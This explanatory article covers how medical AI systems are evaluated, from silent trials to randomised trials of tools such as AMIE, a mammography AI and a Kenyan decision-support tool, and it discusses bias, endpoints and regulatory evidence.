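Sometimes the researchers know before the trial that inputs will be missing. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts death in hospital after surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The original model used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925. The live version used 32, partly because the system supplying real-time data had limited capacity. Most of the dropped inputs were timestamps that barely affected the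 predictions, but two, including the code for the surgical procedure, didn't exist until after the operation.

The live model's AUROC was 0.87, still better than the 0.81 for the standard risk grade that anaesthesiologists assign before surgery. At the model's best threshold, only 6% of the patients it flagged died. The missing inputs may not explain the whole drop from 0.925, because the original test included outpatients, while the live system covered only inpatients at the hospital with the sicker patients, among whom it is harder to tell who will die.

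Accuracy doesn't always fall between the retrospective test and the silent trial. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026), a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted whether children with heart conditions would have a short or long stay. Over six months and about 1,050 patients, it was right 78% of the time, which was consistent with its retrospective results.

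### A silent trial of a language model

Some cancer drugs work by removing natural limits on the immune system, which can lead it to attack healthy organs. These side effects can be fatal, and doctors often describe them only in free-text notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Boston built a system to find six types, including inflammation of the lungs and of the heart muscle. It uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model OpenAI released in 2025, with separate prompts to detect a side effect, grade its severity, and extract how likely the doctor thought it was that the drug caused it. The system does the first two steps three times and uses another prompt to settle disagreements. It costs about two cents per note.

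The researchers tested it in three phases:

| Phase | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | 263 notes on patients treated between 2015 and 2024 | F1 score of 0.92 for current side effects |
| Silent trial, May to July 2025 | 884 new notes | F1 score of 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones |
| Randomised crossover study | 20 old notes, read by 17 research staff with and without the system | Median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds |

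The two F1 scores for current side effects aren't strictly comparable, because the score from the silent trial combines detection with the labels for cause and certainty. But the system scored 0.92 or 0.93 on each of these tasks in the old notes, so most of the fall is probably real. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to newer note templates and a wider range of patients and writing styles, but they didn't test these explanations separately. Side effects may also have been rarer in everyday notes than in the researchers' sample, which would lower the PPV, and with it the F1 score, even if the system were just as good at recognising them.

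An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes of the silent trial and agreed closely on which side effects were present (kappa 0.91). The assistant then checked the other 782 alone. The researchers also measured how often people overrode the system's answers, so the checkers may have seen those answers before deciding.

In the third phase, staff agreed with one another on severity at 0.22 and 0.51 on two sets of notes when they worked alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With the system's suggestions, they agreed at 0.85 and 0.82. Gallifant and colleagues think agreement probably rose because staff anchored on the suggestions, and they warn that people may accept the system's errors as well. A checker in a silent trial should therefore record a verdict before seeing the model's.

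With the system's help, staff graded all six side effects correctly in 25.9% of notes, compared with 19.4% without it, a barely statistically significant difference. These notes came from the retrospective collection, on which the system had done better than on new notes, so the benefit in everyday work could be smaller. No phase measured whether patients got treatment sooner.

### How common silent trials are

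*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in February 2026, searched for silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 qualified, from 16 countries. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC and PPV. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians at the hospital found, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. Few discussed how staff or patients would use the system. The review does not include trials that hospitals ran for their own purposes and never published.

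Researchers who want to make silent trials routine have formed an international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for the group in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that hospitals lack evidence of how AI systems perform locally, and that a silent trial can supply it without affecting patients. A silent trial can also show whether the hospital's computers can run the system securely, which alert threshold suits the local patients, and whether the model is fair to different patient groups. CANAIRI is writing guidance for running these trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads the group, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that she would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine.

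The results in Toronto and London support her position, because nobody could have told from the retrospective figures which model would fail. The main objection is the cost. Cloud computing for Stanford's five-week trial cost less than $300, but the hospital also needed engineers, data scientists, and specialists in its record system and network security. A small hospital may have none of these, and requiring every hospital to run its own trial could keep useful tools out of the hospitals with the fewest specialists. Shared software such as STEP would reduce the work, but each hospital would still have to connect it to its own records.

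### Whether anyone would act on the output

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would act on the model's output or whether patients would benefit. Yousef and colleagues similarly write that a silent trial in pathology can suggest that a model might save time but can't directly establish that it reduces pathologists' workload.

The UCLA study illustrates the difference because it was silent only for its first ten months. From March 2022, patients with a high score appeared on a list that about ten anaesthesiologists could see, and the hospital asked them to review it during weekday shifts. The response rate to a short survey about the flagged patients was 9.4%. Doctors reported evaluating 260 cases and acted on 35 of them, for example by ordering more tests. Deaths among high-risk patients didn't change significantly. Wingert and colleagues point out that when a model predicts a high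 risk of death, there is often no clear way to lower it.

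## Live studies and randomised trials

Once clinicians or patients can see a model's output, whether it helps is a separate question from whether it is accurate. An accurate model does not help if doctors ignore it or would have done the same without it, and a less accurate one can help if it prompts a check that busy staff often forget.

In a live study, the prediction can also affect the recorded outcome it is checked against. The breathless woman's doctor may order a scan because of the model's 30%, which the doctor wouldn't see in a silent trial. Flagged patients then get more scans, so doctors find more of their clots, while a clot in an unflagged patient is more likely to go unnoticed. Both effects make the model look more accurate. Successful treatment can make it look less accurate, as when an alert leads doctors to prevent the sepsis it predicted. A doctor who is unsure may also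 record the diagnosis the model suggested. Researchers who study only patients whose doctors saw the output usually can't separate these effects.

### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. At the end, AMIE told the patient which conditions were possible, and the clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician due to see them.

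Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of the three then read AMIE's transcripts and scored its lists against that diagnosis, first separately and then together. The final diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list for 88 patients (90%), among the first three for 73 (about 75%) and first for 55 (56%).

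The internists were blinded when they set the diagnosis, but the clinicians whose notes they relied on were not. In 44 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they had read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis was largely the clinician's judgement, possibly made after reading AMIE's list. AMIE scored slightly higher on these patients than on the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. Some clinicians may have borrowed from the list, or minor complaints may just be easier to diagnose, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

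The researchers also had physicians rate AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans without labels showing the source. The ratings did not differ significantly for the diagnoses or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had more information than AMIE because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. AMIE's lists were usually longer, so the researchers cut them to the length of the clinicians' lists to hide their origin, but this only partly worked. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

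No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also a select group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. Halfway through, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE was responding too slowly, so the 90% is an average over two versions of the system.

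The larger limitation is that every patient used AMIE, so nobody knows how many of the 98 would have received the right diagnosis without it, or whether they would have received it earlier or later. The researchers called this a feasibility study and asked for larger comparative ones. Google has started one with the healthcare provider Included Health, which Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. It will recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare the AI with standard clinical practice. A later Google Research post, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describes the study as ongoing, and Google does not appear to have published any results.

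### Why a prompt response is not a fair comparison

Researchers sometimes draw a comparison group from the patients in a live study. A well-known example is the study of TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if it was not confirmed in that time. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slower ones, not TREWS with ordinary care.

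Clinicians may respond faster to patients with typical symptoms than to frail patients or those with a confusing mix of illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway. Patients who got a quick response would then do better even if the alert had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the severity of patients' illness, which would remove this error if the record captured that severity. Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, argued that adjusting for severity was not enough, and tested this with an alert they knew to be useless.

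Researchers took records from emergency departments in San Diego and Atlanta and replaced the model with a simulated coin, flipped repeatedly from triage until it came up heads. That moment counted as the alert. If a patient with sepsis already had a lactate result above 1 by then, the program put her in the "prompt" group 60% of the time. All other patients with sepsis went into the "late" group. In San Diego, 3.3% of the prompt group died, compared with 6.4% of the late group. In Atlanta the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. The gap remained after adjusting for age, other illnesses, lactate level and organ function, and disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all. Having a result shows that staff were already investigating her.

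The experiment shows that this design can produce a large mortality gap when there is no real effect, even after the usual adjustments. It doesn't prove that TREWS was useless, because the researchers deliberately built the bias into their groups, and how far real clinicians' responses followed the same pattern is unknown. Two of the researchers had also co-founded Healcisio, a company with an interest in the field. Adams and colleagues said that randomised trials were needed to confirm their findings, but later writers have sometimes dropped that caution. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes Adams and colleagues' study as a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality. The study was prospective and multisite, but nobody was randomised.

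### Randomising patients, clinicians or wards

A randomised trial assigns the model by chance, so clinicians' habits and patients' frailty are spread across both groups. Researchers can choose what to randomise, and choosing patients makes the two groups most alike and requires the fewest people. This works well when staff handle each case separately, as when radiologists read mammograms. But if the same doctor treats patients in both groups, the method works badly because she may apply what she learned from the model to patients for whom she can't see its output.

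Contamination occurs when some of a tool's benefit spreads to the control group, and it usually makes a useful model look less useful. Suppose a tool would prevent 20 of every 100 errors, but a quarter of that benefit spreads to the control group. The trial will then measure an effect of about 15 prevented errors per 100 and need nearly 80% more patients to detect it.

Randomising clinicians reduces the problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a Kenyan trial of a language model that randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. Only the AI group's logins showed the tool, but clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could discuss cases. The researchers excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups, and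 a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool.

Randomising groups also has a statistical cost, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Each additional patient therefore provides less new information. The loss is:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × ICC

The ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. The Kenyan trial analysed about 91 patients per clinician. If the ICC were 0.01, the design effect would be 1.9, and the trial's 9,347 patients would provide as much information as about 4,900 individually randomised ones. Adding clinicians improves precision much more than adding patients per clinician.

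If the model sends alerts to a whole team, researchers usually randomise wards or hospitals. Hospital managers may not want to leave half the wards without the alert, so some trials introduce it in steps. Every ward starts without the alert, and wards get it in random order. Researchers must then account for changes over time. Suppose four wards switch on a useless alert one after another over five periods, while the death rate falls by one percentage point per period, from 10% to 6%, for unrelated reasons. The death rate averages 9% without the alert and 7% with it, because wards used the alert mostly in the later periods. Comparing wards with and without the alert in the same period removes this false benefit.

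The SCREEN trial introduced an electronic sepsis alert in steps. According to Critical Care Reviews, the same algorithm ran on the control wards with its alerts hidden. This design combines a silent trial with a live one, so the researchers can measure accuracy where nobody could respond to the alerts and measure benefit by comparing the wards. They planned to include 65,250 patients to detect a fall of less than one percentage point in hospital deaths.

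### Mammography and the cancers that screening missed

The endpoint is the outcome that a trial uses to compare the groups. In trials of AI for cancer screening, the number of cancers found can be a misleading endpoint, because some small cancers would never have caused harm and finding more of them isn't necessarily a benefit. The Swedish MASAI trial instead used interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. Patients or doctors usually notice these cancers because of symptoms, so the count doesn't depend on how many women the AI flagged.

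*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, whom researchers randomised individually between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the AI group, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

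| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (approximate) | 82 | 93 |
| Cancers found at screening (worked out from the sensitivity) | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, defined in advance as no more than 20% worse, rather than to show a reduction. The upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work, so a non-inferior result is already valuable to a screening programme short of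 radiologists.

The public reports went further, with ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reporting that the AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the trial's best estimate, but with a p-value of 0.41 it could easily be due to chance. The trial also found fewer large tumours among the interval cancers (38 compared with 48), which Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive counts.

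The rise in sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. If the AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next round. The trial's two-year results can't show whether that will happen or whether fewer women will die.

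### Better notes in Kenya

The Kenyan trial had the opposite problem, because its endpoint mattered to patients but was too rare. It took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the clinician typed. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to acknowledge red ones before continuing.

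*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a non-randomised study of the tool, covering 39,849 visits at Penda. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not significant. Penda and OpenAI employees carried out the study.

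The randomised trial's endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by an expert panel. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed because chance had distributed the clinicians unevenly. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. The researchers had planned to use the adjusted result, but an effect that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of benefit.

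The trial was too small for an outcome this rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group, even if it randomises patients individually. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The organisers decided not to extend the trial.

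Clinicians' notes improved with AI Consult. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The University of Birmingham reported this result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, and a fuller note can make the same care look better to a reviewer. Measures closer to treatment itself, such as correct antibiotic use and treatment for high blood pressure, showed no clear difference. Antibiotic costs were 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the main results.

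Clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered 71.6% of the decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. The trial therefore measured the effect of a tool that staff were free to ignore, which is what a clinic manager needs to know. A clinic whose staff followed more of the advice might do better.

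A process endpoint, such as how quickly patients get antibiotics, is much easier to change than a patient outcome. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. The result is useful if faster antibiotics reduce deaths in those patients, which is an assumption built into the trial's endpoint.

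### Certified software that didn't improve accuracy

A trial can randomise doctors without involving patients. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues did this in the ALLIANCE trial, released as a preprint in 2026. They tested Prof. Valmed, a language model product that has held the European CE mark for medical devices since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes how 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each worked through three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases, taken from published reports. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists. Half used Prof. Valmed, and the others could use any source except language models, according to the registry entry on Syfrah.

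| | With Prof. Valmed | With other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures for physicians' accuracy before using any help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Without the control group, these figures would have suggested that the software raised accuracy by half, when ordinary reference sources raised it just as much. Physicians using the software did reach their answers in less than half the time. Their average confidence also rose from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy. The software alone got 33.3% right, the same as the physicians who used it, which fits the researchers' finding that many relied on it too much.

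The trial is small, with 42 correct answers in each group, so a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction remains possible. Three cases are too few to represent rheumatology, and the result could have been quite different if the software had recognised one more of the three diseases. The published cases may also have been in the underlying model's training data, although if so, that didn't improve its performance much here.

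An earlier trial with some of the same researchers had a different result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional sources and the model alone. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287. The users, software and cases all differed between the trials, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results. The physicians in ALLIANCE may have accepted the software's answer too quickly.

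### How many authorised devices have been tested

Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. Their survey appeared in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026. The percentages reported by HealthDay (2026) and the counts in 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* give the following totals:

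| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised AI devices | 1,357 | 100% |
| With a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that most of these devices are for radiology, and that only 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered prospective trial. The FDA authorises many devices through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Companies can therefore legally sell a device without showing that it improves patients' health.

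The survey probably misses some trials. It matched devices to entries in ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, so it could miss a trial that didn't name the product or was listed in another register, as the Kenyan trial was. Some devices also don't need a trial with deaths as the endpoint. If a program only measures the size of a heart chamber, checking its measurements may be enough. But even if the survey missed nine out of ten outcome trials, about 98% of the devices would have no such trial.

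Published studies give a more favourable impression. Only three of the 11 studies in the review of sepsis alerts looked at what happened when hospitals used the alerts. All three reported better treatment processes, and two reported benefits for patients. But only the Thai study was randomised. Another was TREWS, and the third compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the alert, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

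Researchers are also more likely to publish successful trials. If 40 of 100 trials succeed, and researchers publish 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures, then 36 of the 54 published trials (67%) will be successes. Results had been posted for only 12 of the 34 devices with registered trials, though some of those trials may still be running. Easy endpoints can also produce a high success rate. An alert that tells staff to give antibiotics will usually lead them to give antibiotics sooner, and a tool that checks notes will usually improve the notes.

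### Whether fast-changing models can wait for trials

Companies can replace a model several times before a trial of it is published. The women in the MASAI trial joined in 2021 and 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. Agweyu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and their paper was accepted in June 2026. They call their result "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". If newer models give better advice, a negative trial of an old one could discourage clinics from using a tool that now works.

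Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, conclude that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI because they are slow and assume the product will not change. They recommend continuously monitoring a model's accuracy and its users' patients, with agreed rules for when a warning sign should trigger a formal study. They still want randomisation, but in pragmatic trials within ordinary care and in adaptive trials, whose rules let researchers change the model or drop a group during the trial.

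Abulibdeh and colleagues start from the opposite position, writing in a passage quoted by epocrates that AI tools "must be life-tested before they can be called life-saving" and that patients currently bear the risk of unproven products. They want the FDA to require evidence in stages, as it does for drugs. Developers would test a device on representative old records before clearance, study it in routine care around the time of clearance, and run trials of patient outcomes at several centres afterwards. A device could therefore reach patients before its outcome trial finished, so their position is closer to that of Fosset and colleagues than it first appears. The two groups still disagree, mainly over whether a company can keep selling a device without ever running that trial, and whether a new version needs a new trial.

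The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for only 12 weeks and followed them for 14 days, so it finished sooner than most models are replaced. Much of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and peer review, and researchers could shorten it by releasing results early. But detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would have required roughly 21,600 patients. The same clinics would have needed at least six months to enrol that many, and by then they might well have wanted a newer model. MASAI took years because interval cancers take two years to appear, regardless of how quickly models change.

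Some of a trial's findings also still apply after the model is replaced. In Kenya, clinicians didn't act on much of the good advice, and patients' outcomes depended on many things outside the clinic. A better model would not automatically change either. Monitoring alone is a poor substitute for a trial because, without a control group, it can't separate the model's effect from a change in the patients or from the kind of bias that TREWS's critics described. Continued randomisation can, for example by withholding the tool from a randomly chosen group after it goes into use.

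One workable compromise is to randomise clinics or clinicians to a service rather than to a single model version. The protocol would state in advance which changes are allowed, and each new version would have to pass a silent test before use. The result then applies to the service with its updates. Researchers can check whether the effect changed after each update, though they would rarely have enough patients to measure each version separately. The evidence needed before a tool is first used on patients depends on the potential harm. A tool that reminds a clinician to record a temperature can reasonably go into use during its trial. The case for waiting is much stronger for a tool that removes a second radiologist, as in MASAI, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years.
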